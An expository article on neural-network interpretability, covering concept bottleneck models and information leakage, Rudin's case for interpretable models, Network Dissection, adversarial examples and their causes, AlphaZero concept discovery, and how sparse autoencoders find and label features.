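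A detector can carry information beyond its named concept because it outputs a graded score rather than a plain yes or no. The score depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between yes and no. Suppose a 9 typically scores 0.02 on "is a 4" and a 0 scores 0.0001. Both scores mean "almost certainly not a 4", but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell a 9 from a 0. In the experiment, the "is a 4" score closely tracked the main way the pictures varied, and that one quantity was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the detectors before the second part of the model, so nothing in training had pushed them to encode odd and even.

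Leakage can also hide the fact that a concept is missing. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent yes-or-no properties and trained a model to predict whether at least two were true, giving it concepts for only the first two. Those two settle the answer only when they agree; otherwise it depends on the third. A classifier given the true values of the first two should therefore reach an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half.) The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried almost all the information it needed about the third property.

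Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same thing on the knee x-rays. They trained models with one concept each and compared each model with a predictor given that concept's true value. For the tenth concept, a single clinical sign, the true value gave an error of 0.80. The joint model's one number labelled as that sign gave an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 the model achieved with all ten concepts.

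Margeloiu and colleagues thought sequential training mostly avoided leakage, because its errors were close to those from the true concepts. But for nine of the ten concepts, the sequential model's errors were slightly lower than the true value allowed, by as much as 0.09. This fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that leakage doesn't require joint training.

They also mapped which pixels most affected each score in the bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the legs. They acknowledge that such maps may be poorly suited to this purpose. Still, the result is unsurprising because every bird of a species was labelled with the same concept values, so a detector that recognised the species by its head would also predict the wing pattern correctly.

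Leakage undermines much of the purpose of naming concepts. A doctor who replaces a leaky score with the true value also removes the other information in it, which f may have been using. Leakage also misleads people about which concepts matter. In the three-property experiment, it made one of the two named concepts appear more important than it was.

The obvious remedies help only partly. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding a spare score to absorb the missing concept, but it didn't reliably do so and sometimes picked up parts of the named ones. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated failed because uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. Even yes-or-no outputs can leak extra information when there are enough of them, because together they can identify an input quite precisely. An ordinary bottleneck model trains each internal score to predict its concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck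 in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a stricter "minimal" version that also trains the score to be predictable from the concept, which penalises the score for containing anything else.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage. The three-property experiment shows one reason to accept it, since leakage there made up for an incomplete list. But a developer who accepts leakage for that reason should no longer treat the named scores as a full account of the decision.

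### Recent tests of robustness

Koh and colleagues' background test suggested that named concepts could make a classifier less brittle, but *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) is less encouraging. It altered images either by adding noise to an image generator's internal code or by changing named concepts in the picture. On two datasets, including the birds, the bottleneck model's final answers were less robust than a standard model's, though its concept scores stayed fairly stable even when up to ten concepts had changed.

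That stability may not be a good sign, because an accurate concept layer should register ten different concepts if a picture really has them. But ten is a small share of a list of a hundred or more, so a limited overall change is partly to be expected. Either way, stable concept scores did not guarantee a stable answer.

Some concepts are also much more fragile than others. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) measured how much each concept's score in three bottleneck models changed under ten kinds of image corruption. Most scores changed little, but a minority changed two to three times as much. The fragile concepts were largely the same for every kind of corruption, so a developer could identify them in advance. In one model, whose concepts were pieces cut from images, small, blurry slivers were more fragile than large, sharp pieces that showed whole objects.

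A person can remove a concept that the model shouldn't be using, but this works only if the model has also learned better evidence to use instead. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports a test in which beds appeared with cats in the training pictures and with dogs in the test pictures. The researchers set the "cat" concept to zero without retraining. A bottleneck model that added up weighted concepts then recognised none of the beds, because it had relied entirely on cats. A model that combined its concepts more flexibly kept 82% accuracy on beds. Across six such shifts, both kinds of model began at about 85%. After the removals, the additive model averaged 78% and the more flexible one averaged 83%.

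### Language models with concept layers

A bird guide can list the useful features of birds, but nobody has a comparable list of all the concepts a language model needs. Developers have responded by using very long lists and giving models capacity for unlisted concepts. *Steerling-8B*, a language model from Guide Labs with 8.4 billion weights, has a bottleneck layer with 33,732 medical concepts, according to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). A user can replace any predicted concept score with a chosen value while the model is running.

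*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model with both "known" concepts, which have labels during training, and "unknown" ones that it discovers for itself. For each concept c the model learns a direction, e_c. To push the text towards that concept, a user adds the direction to the model's activation h at every layer from a chosen one onward:

h ← h + γe_c

The number γ sets the strength of the steering. Researchers can steer ordinary language models in much the same way, but they first have to estimate the direction from the finished model's activations, and the result depends on how they estimate it. Here the model already uses the direction to make its predictions, which is an advantage for the known concepts. Someone still has to work out afterwards what the unknown concepts mean, as with the features from a sparse autoencoder. *Interpretable and Steerable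 Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines the two methods.

Steering tests typically give only a rough measure of whether a concept affects the output. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) used 100 simple concepts, such as "religion" and "space". Its models, with about 1.3 billion weights, continued 30 news story openings at different steering strengths. Another language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how far it had moved towards the concept. A high concept rating would mean that the "religion" direction makes text more religious, but the direction could still carry other information too, as happened in the smaller bottleneck models.

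Being able to change a concept also doesn't mean one can fix a mistake. *Interpretability without actionability* tested *Steerling-8B* alongside an ordinary language model. According to its subtitle, such methods "cannot correct language model errors", even when the internal representations are nearly perfect.

### Rudin's argument and the pneumonia model

The case for named concepts is much stronger when the data already records them, so nobody has to detect them in pixels or prose. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build readable models from the start rather than explain opaque ones afterward. She denies that this usually means giving up accuracy. On well-prepared, structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and blood pressure, simple models often do about as well as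 complicated ones.

One of her examples is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It uses only age, sex and the number of previous offences, yet it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts have used and whose formula is secret. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats her proposed standard that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

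Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known medical example in 2015. In the 1990s, a neural network had been the most accurate model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Researchers decided not to use it on patients because a more readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The network had probably learned this too, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

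Caruana's team built a model that was both readable and accurate. It calculates a patient's risk, expressed as log-odds, as

β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve for one item in the patient's record, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of items. A doctor can look at every curve and surface separately. The model's AUC was about 0.86, slightly better than that of a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. Its asthma term showed the dangerous pattern plainly, and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Doctors could delete or redraw either term and leave the others unchanged.

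The model learned the error even though its parts were readable. Reading those parts allowed someone to find the error, but only because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A misleading pattern that nobody had reason to doubt could have stayed in the model, even though it was just as readable.

### When named elements succeed

Named elements do best when the list contains nearly everything the answer depends on. The knee x-rays come close, because radiologists use the same ten signs to assign a grade. Margeloiu and colleagues found an error of only 0.16 with the true values of all ten signs, but between 0.42 and 0.44 with predicted values. So the list was adequate, and most of the error with predicted values came from the detectors. Patient records suit Rudin's argument so well because a nurse or laboratory has already measured the elements, usually far more reliably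 than a program can recognise "furry" in a photograph.

The final decision should also depend only on what the names describe. Independent training comes closest to this, because the second part of the model learns from true concept values and so can't learn to exploit leaked information. Margeloiu and colleagues think it may be the only one of the three training schemes that achieves the intended benefits of bottleneck models. However, its error rate on the bird dataset was 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training, and developers may be reluctant to accept that increase.

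Finally, the link between the concepts and the correct answer has to hold wherever people use the classifier. Black wings indicate the same species in a forest and in a coffee shop, so named concepts helped when the backgrounds changed. The link between asthma and survival was not stable, and a perfectly accurate asthma detector would not have made it stable.

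## Do networks rely on patterns that people have no names for?

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, which works from a list of concepts, an ordinary network is trained to use any pattern that improves its predictions, whether or not people have a word for it. Image classifiers contain many detectors for familiar things such as lamps and snow. They also seem to use patterns that people don't notice, although researchers disagree about what these patterns are.

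### Matching neurons to a list of words

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured how many neurons match concepts that already have names. It combined several collections of labelled images to cover 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels marked exactly which pixels showed the concept.

In the image networks they studied, each neuron applies the same weights at every position in a picture, so its output is a map of where it is active. Bau and colleagues kept only the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations and compared those places with the pixels labelled for each concept. Their score is the overlap divided by the total area that either one covers:

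IoU(k, c) = |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / |Mₖ ∪ L_c|

Here Mₖ is the set of pixels where neuron k is highly active, and L_c is the set labelled with concept c. Suppose a neuron is highly active on 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 600, and 200 pixels are in both sets. The score for "lamp" is 200/1,400, or about 0.14. Each neuron gets the label with the highest score, and it counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

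A neuron can detect an object well without covering its outline, so even a threshold that low can pick out good detectors. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, describe a neuron that scored only 0.09 for "airplane". On a separate collection of photographs, it distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy (with both groups weighted equally). The network had learned to name scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar" without ever being given a label for airplanes.

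In the 2017 study, people could describe 194 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies places. They accepted the automatic label for 71% of those 194, or a little over half of the layer. That leaves 62 neurons that people couldn't describe and roughly 56 that they could describe but that had no acceptable automatic label. Bau and colleagues warn that a neuron will score badly if its concept is missing from the list used for labeling. In the first layer, people accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

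Neurons that match words affect the network's accuracy. In the 2020 study, of 512 neurons, the four most important for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without those four, the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Guessing would give 50%.

A network doesn't need individual neurons that detect familiar concepts to perform well. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, which mixes the neurons together without losing any information. The number of distinct concepts detected by individual neurons fell by 80%. But when the later layers were retrained on the rotated activations, the network was 51.7% accurate, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. A low count of detected concepts therefore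 doesn't show that a layer lacks familiar concepts, since they may lie along directions that combine neurons.

### Adversarial examples

Better evidence for unnamed patterns comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. To make one, an attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the pixel values slightly in the direction that increases it. The attacker repeats this many times, keeping the picture within a fixed distance of the original.

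In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network classified 95% of new photographs correctly, but none after an attack that moved each photograph by a distance of at most 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a photograph, alters each number by less than 1% of its full range.

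Learned networks are brittle too, but in a different way from the hand-built classifiers they replaced. When a letter reader failed because a pen skipped, or an expert system failed because a manufacturer brought out a new machine, a person could see what had changed. With an adversarial example, a person sees no relevant change, and someone usually has to search for the alteration that causes the failure. Learned networks can also fail on ordinary changes, as the standard bird classifier did when Koh and colleagues shuffled the backgrounds.

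### Predictive patterns that people don't see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the right answer. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, which is the definition that Elhage and colleagues later considered too broad. Let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is useful if, on average, it agrees with the label:

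E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. For example, suppose ear shape measures +2 in cats and −2 in dogs, a faint texture measures +0.1 in cats and −0.1 in dogs, and an attacker can shift either measurement by up to 0.3. In a picture of a cat, the attacker can lower the ear measurement only to 1.7, but can lower the texture measurement to −0.2, which indicates a dog. Both features always distinguish cats from dogs in unaltered pictures, so ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for using the texture.

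To test this on real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on attacked pictures, which made it much harder to fool. This procedure is called adversarial training. They then built a new training set that kept mainly the features this robust network used. For each photograph, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activation in the robust network's last hidden layer as the first. They gave the adjusted picture the first photograph's label. Whatever remained of the random photograph was useless for predicting that label, because they had picked the photograph without regard to category. They then trained a fresh network on the new set in the ordinary way. As a control, they built another set using an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

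| Training method and training pictures | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | After attacks of size 0.25 | After attacks of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures built with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures built with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

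The network in the third row was trained without any attacks, yet it resisted them far better than the first network. This suggests that vulnerability depends partly on which patterns the training pictures contain. But it was much less accurate than the second network under attacks of either size. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this gap partly to differences between the constructed pictures and real photographs.

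In their second experiment, they altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network would put it in a different category, and labelled it with that category. A picture that still looked exactly like a dog might now be labelled "frog". To a person, the whole collection seemed mislabelled. They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels.

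With the new categories picked at random, the network was 63.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every category had a fixed replacement, so that every dog was labeled "frog". A network that had learned from the visible dogs would then call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal about real frogs from changes people could barely detect in pictures of dogs.

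Different networks may learn the same faint patterns, which could also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues used a network called ResNet-50 to make the stricter set, then trained networks with five different designs on it. The designs that learned most from the set were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

### Objections to this account

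The alterations might have added faint traces of features that people can see, such as a frog's outline. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who measured this effect in the version with random labels and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. The objection is weaker against the stricter version, where the visible dog pointed to the wrong answer in every picture.

Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns. He constructed image alterations that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others, and a new network trained on the altered images couldn't learn to classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples and allow that there may be others.

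It is also unclear how foreign these patterns are to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed the labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did much better than chance on most of them. The paper accepts that non-robust features are real and predictive. It suggests that people may miss them because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because they can't combine fine detail from all over an image.

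Ilyas and colleagues concluded that, as long as networks rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This conclusion is stronger than their experiments support. They showed that non-robust features are predictive as a group, but they didn't isolate any single feature and find that people couldn't describe it.

### Interference as a rival explanation

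Adversarial examples might instead come from superposition, in which a network stores features along overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues found that their very small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they packed in more features per dimension, but hesitated to say how much this mattered in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause.

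Suppose a network detects a frog when its "frog" feature reads above 0.4, and fifty other features each overlap with that feature by 0.1. An ordinary picture might contain three of the fifty at full strength, which adds 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the frog reading and leaves it below the threshold. An attacker can instead raise all fifty by 0.1 each, which adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the network detects a frog. The alteration would look like noise even if every feature had an ordinary name, because it combines a little of fifty unrelated things.

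Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, they could not measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders as a rough guide. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. An attack with many steps also raised the average number of active dictionary features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack barely changed it.

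The result about robust versions favours superposition over non-robust features less clearly than Gorton and Lewis suggest. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues think, the network has fewer features to store. Its activations would therefore be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct under either explanation.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more precise test. They trained small networks to compress evidence about many classes into fewer dimensions. The most effective small change to an input should then be

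δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions for the original class and the attacker's target. The attacks they found by ordinary search pointed almost exactly this way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempted attacks all failed. Attacks also transferred between networks when the overlaps were similar. The success rate was 98% when the training data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 5% when it left the arrangement free.

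The evidence from realistic classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps in it predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89, but the classifier was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap in this layer therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate classifier. Overlap in earlier layers might explain more, but the experiment didn't measure it. They claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, and say that other causes may matter more in some networks.

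Both causes could easily operate in the same network, and nobody has measured their relative size. If interference were the only cause, researchers could in principle name every feature in a network and still find it brittle. If non-robust features are also involved, a list of features that people recognise will leave out part of what the network uses to classify ordinary pictures correctly. The relabelling experiment is the best evidence that non-robust features are involved, though Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations in that experiment contained combinations of useful circuits that interfere with one another. They didn't test this.

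### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Some unfamiliar patterns may be ideas that people can learn. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although it had never trained on human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lacked.

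They began with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero plans by searching through possible continuations, so for each position the researchers had a line of play it preferred and others it rejected. They looked for a direction v in its activations that separated the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most of the entries at zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

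Most of the resulting directions were useless. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games, which left about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

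Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
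| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. This is encouraging but far from conclusive. Individual gains ranged from one puzzle to five, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. No comparison group studied random AlphaZero puzzles, so the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style as well as, or instead of, the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from the concept's own positions than from random ones.

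In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where a grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained, using only ordinary chess vocabulary, that the advanced pawn would become a target. Schut and colleagues think much of the novelty lay in how AlphaZero combined familiar ideas and when it applied them. For example, it gave less weight than people do to keeping its pieces and more to space.

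### Should people invent new words?

Schut and colleagues taught by example because no vocabulary for these concepts existed. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes creating one. It assumes that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and argues that new words would let people refer to a machine's concepts briefly and combine those words with the rest of language.

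A new word could also prevent a false sense of familiarity. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was favourable or unfavourable, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call the neuron's concept something like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Familiar names can mislead in bottleneck models, for example, because a score named after one concept can carry information about others.

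Researchers added new words to a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers. They used examples of preferred responses to learn the numbers for each new word, leaving the model's weights unchanged. People could then use these words in ordinary requests. One word controlled the length of responses, another made them more varied, and a third stood for what the model itself treats as a good response.

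The first two words convey human ideas to the model, so only the third helps explain the model. Even then, people have to read the responses that word produces and work out what the model rates as good. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean one understands it.

Hewitt and colleagues grant that people may be able to describe any concept in existing words if they write at enough length, but argue that long descriptions are awkward to reuse. People could manage without the word "house", but they would struggle to discuss houseboats. This is a good argument that new words would be convenient, but the authors' concession means that people may still be able to describe a concept that nobody has named.

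### Having no name and being impossible to understand

Lacking a name for a pattern and being unable to understand it are different problems, and the evidence so far mostly concerns the first. When Bau and colleagues' list had no good label for a neuron, people could often describe the neuron in ordinary English. The grandmasters could explain some of AlphaZero's plans that had no established name. Names and definitions also don't guarantee understanding. Every number in a HOG description has an exact definition, but doctoral students in computer vision usually couldn't tell what object a set of these numbers represented.

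Non-robust features are the hardest case because people can't see them. But people understand many things they can't see, such as ultraviolet light, by measuring them. If a non-robust feature turned out to be a simple relationship between neighbouring pixels, a researcher could state it exactly and check it with a computer. If it were a sum of thousands of small effects with no shorter description, naming it would not make it easier to understand. Nobody has established which of these is typical. A network may also perform computations that no feature represents, and new names for features would not help explain those.

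A reasonable test of understanding is whether a person can use a concept correctly in cases they haven't studied. By that standard, the grandmasters made real progress with AlphaZero's ideas, but they missed its move in more than half of the new puzzles.

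## How does a sparse autoencoder find features, and who names them?

A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a network's activations without labels. Afterwards people, or more often language models, look at when each direction is active and describe it. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, requires someone to list the concepts before training. People still make choices at every stage of the sparse autoencoder method, and those choices affect which features appear and what they are named.

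### Encoder, decoder and loss

Researchers start by running a large amount of text through a finished language model. They save its activation at one layer for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Each saved activation x is a list of n numbers. The autoencoder turns x into m feature strengths, f, and uses those to calculate an approximation of the original, x̂. Bricken and colleagues write the two steps as

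f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder is an ordinary network layer, with constants bₑ and one row of weights in Wₑ for each feature. Each row measures how far the activation points in that row's direction, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, which gives the feature's strength. The decoder weights W_d have one column per feature, and these columns, d₁ to dₘ, are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each column by its feature's strength and adds the results. The encoder subtracts a baseline, b_d, from the activation at the start, and the decoder adds it back at the end.

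Training adjusts both sets of weights and constants to reduce this loss, averaged over the saved activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², adds up the squared differences between the original and the approximation. The sparsity term adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the total by λ, a positive number the researchers choose. When a dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, many combinations of feature strengths can rebuild the same activation, and the sparsity term favours those with a low total. In practice this leaves most features at zero. Bricken and colleagues also fix the length of every column at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the sparsity term by halving every strength and doubling every column, without changing x̂.

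As a side effect, the sparsity term makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. Suppose a single feature has a true strength of s and the autoencoder estimates it as f. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes back as 0.9, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this shrinkage with a "top-k" step. It keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction term. If k is 2 and the readings are 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the strengths are 0.9, 0, 0.6 and 0. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) used top-k for the same reason. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, mainly used JumpReLU instead, which learns a separate threshold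 for each feature. Readings below the threshold become zero, and those above it are unchanged. The penalty then depends on how many features are active, regardless of their strength.

### Three features in a plane

A small example shows what an encoder can and can't recover. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the network stores three features in directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

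Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) is −½. If these directions are both the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns, with no added constants, each reading equals the feature's own strength minus half the combined strength of the other two.

| True strengths | Readings | Strengths after ReLU | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
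| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | Exact |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | Right direction, half the length |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 | Second feature missing |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Exact |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because the other two readings are negative and ReLU removes them. When two features are active, each lowers the other's reading, so both are recovered at half strength. A weak feature can disappear next to a strong one. This interference does no harm here as long as features occur one at a time, which is why the method depends on sparsity.

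In the last row, the three directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0). The autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly but misses all three features, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the feature strengths are right.

A trained encoder can do better than this on some pairs, because its rows don't have to match the decoder's columns. If the first two features often occur together, training could change the first row to (1, 0.58), which is at right angles to d₂, and the second row to (0, 1.15), which is at right angles to d₁. The encoder would then recover both features at full strength, alone or together. But if the first and third were active together, it would now miss the first and still recover the third at half strength. Since the three directions add up to zero, no encoder of this kind can recover every pair.

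Bricken and colleagues found that trained encoders make adjustments like these, which reduce confusion between features with similar directions. When Neel Nanda replicated their work on another small model, the typical cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5. Real activations have far more than two dimensions, so most overlaps are much smaller than in this example, but many more features are active at once.

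### Human choices in the mathematical phase

Nothing in a sparse autoencoder's training loss refers to a word or a concept. For comparison, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary from concepts they had chosen in advance. They gave GPT-2 Small, a small language model, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". They labelled each sentence with the name that should come next, the repeated name and the order of the names. Their direction for "the next name is Mary" was the average activation for sentences with that answer, minus the average for all the sentences. They describe the choice of labels as crucial. Some sparse autoencoders trained on the same kind of sentence, without the labels, let them edit the labelled properties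 in the model's activations about as effectively.

Human judgement enters the mathematical phase through the choice of settings. Bricken and colleagues looked for a numerical measure of how good a dictionary was. A measure based on total information didn't match their impressions of which features made sense, so they relied on several signals, including looking at the features themselves. This complicates the claim that the features come from the network alone, because although nobody picked the features individually, people preferred settings that produced features they could interpret.

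The most obvious setting is sparsity, which is how few features can be active at once. Gao and colleagues found that allowing more active features made them harder to explain with simple patterns of tokens. Up to a point, it also made the dictionary more likely to include features the researchers had expected to find, such as one for whether a text is favourable. The best number therefore depends on what the dictionary is for.

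Researchers also have to choose the dictionary's size. *ELROND* (2026) trained six dictionaries on 50,000 examples from an image generator, with k fixed at 32. The smallest had 2,048 entries, of which 1,497 were active at least once. The largest had 65,536, of which 9,228 were active at least once. The researchers used the smallest for the rest of their work because most of the extra entries were never active.

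A larger dictionary can also include rarer concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet for features that matched particular animals, foods, cities and chemical elements. A dictionary with N working features was more likely than not to include a concept that appeared slightly less often than once in every N tokens. By this rule, finding a dedicated feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Larger dictionaries also tend to split broad features into narrower ones, so it is unclear whether any one size is correct.

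Because frequency affects which concepts get features, the choice of text matters too. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text much like Claude's own training data, so they couldn't tell which of the two collections had determined whether a concept got a feature. McDougall and colleagues started with dictionaries trained on general text and trained them further on conversations before applying them to chat models. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) treats the number of distinct activations separately from the total number shown during training, since activations can be reused.

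Researchers also decide where in the model to look. Templeton and colleagues took activations from halfway through Claude, where they expected to find abstract features, while Gao and colleagues took them from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

### How language models write the descriptions

At this point a feature is identified only by a number, such as 31,164,353. In the semantic phase, people give it a description. They can write one by reading passages in which the feature is active, but they can't do this for millions of features, so they usually use a language model.

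Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model they were studying and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they selected 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and listed their strengths. They then asked another language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, what the passages had in common. One feature was active on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and Llama's description of it included "directional movement or change, often indicating a return". The researchers estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

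A feature's description depends on which passages are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the passages with the strongest activations gave short, specific descriptions that often didn't fit the weaker ones. Taking passages evenly from ten bands of activation strength sometimes gave descriptions too broad to be useful. Choosing passages at random gave descriptions that covered more of the feature's behaviour but sometimes fit the strongest examples less well. Suppose a feature is strongly active on the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The strongest passages might lead to the description "the Golden Gate Bridge", and a broader selection to "places in San Francisco".

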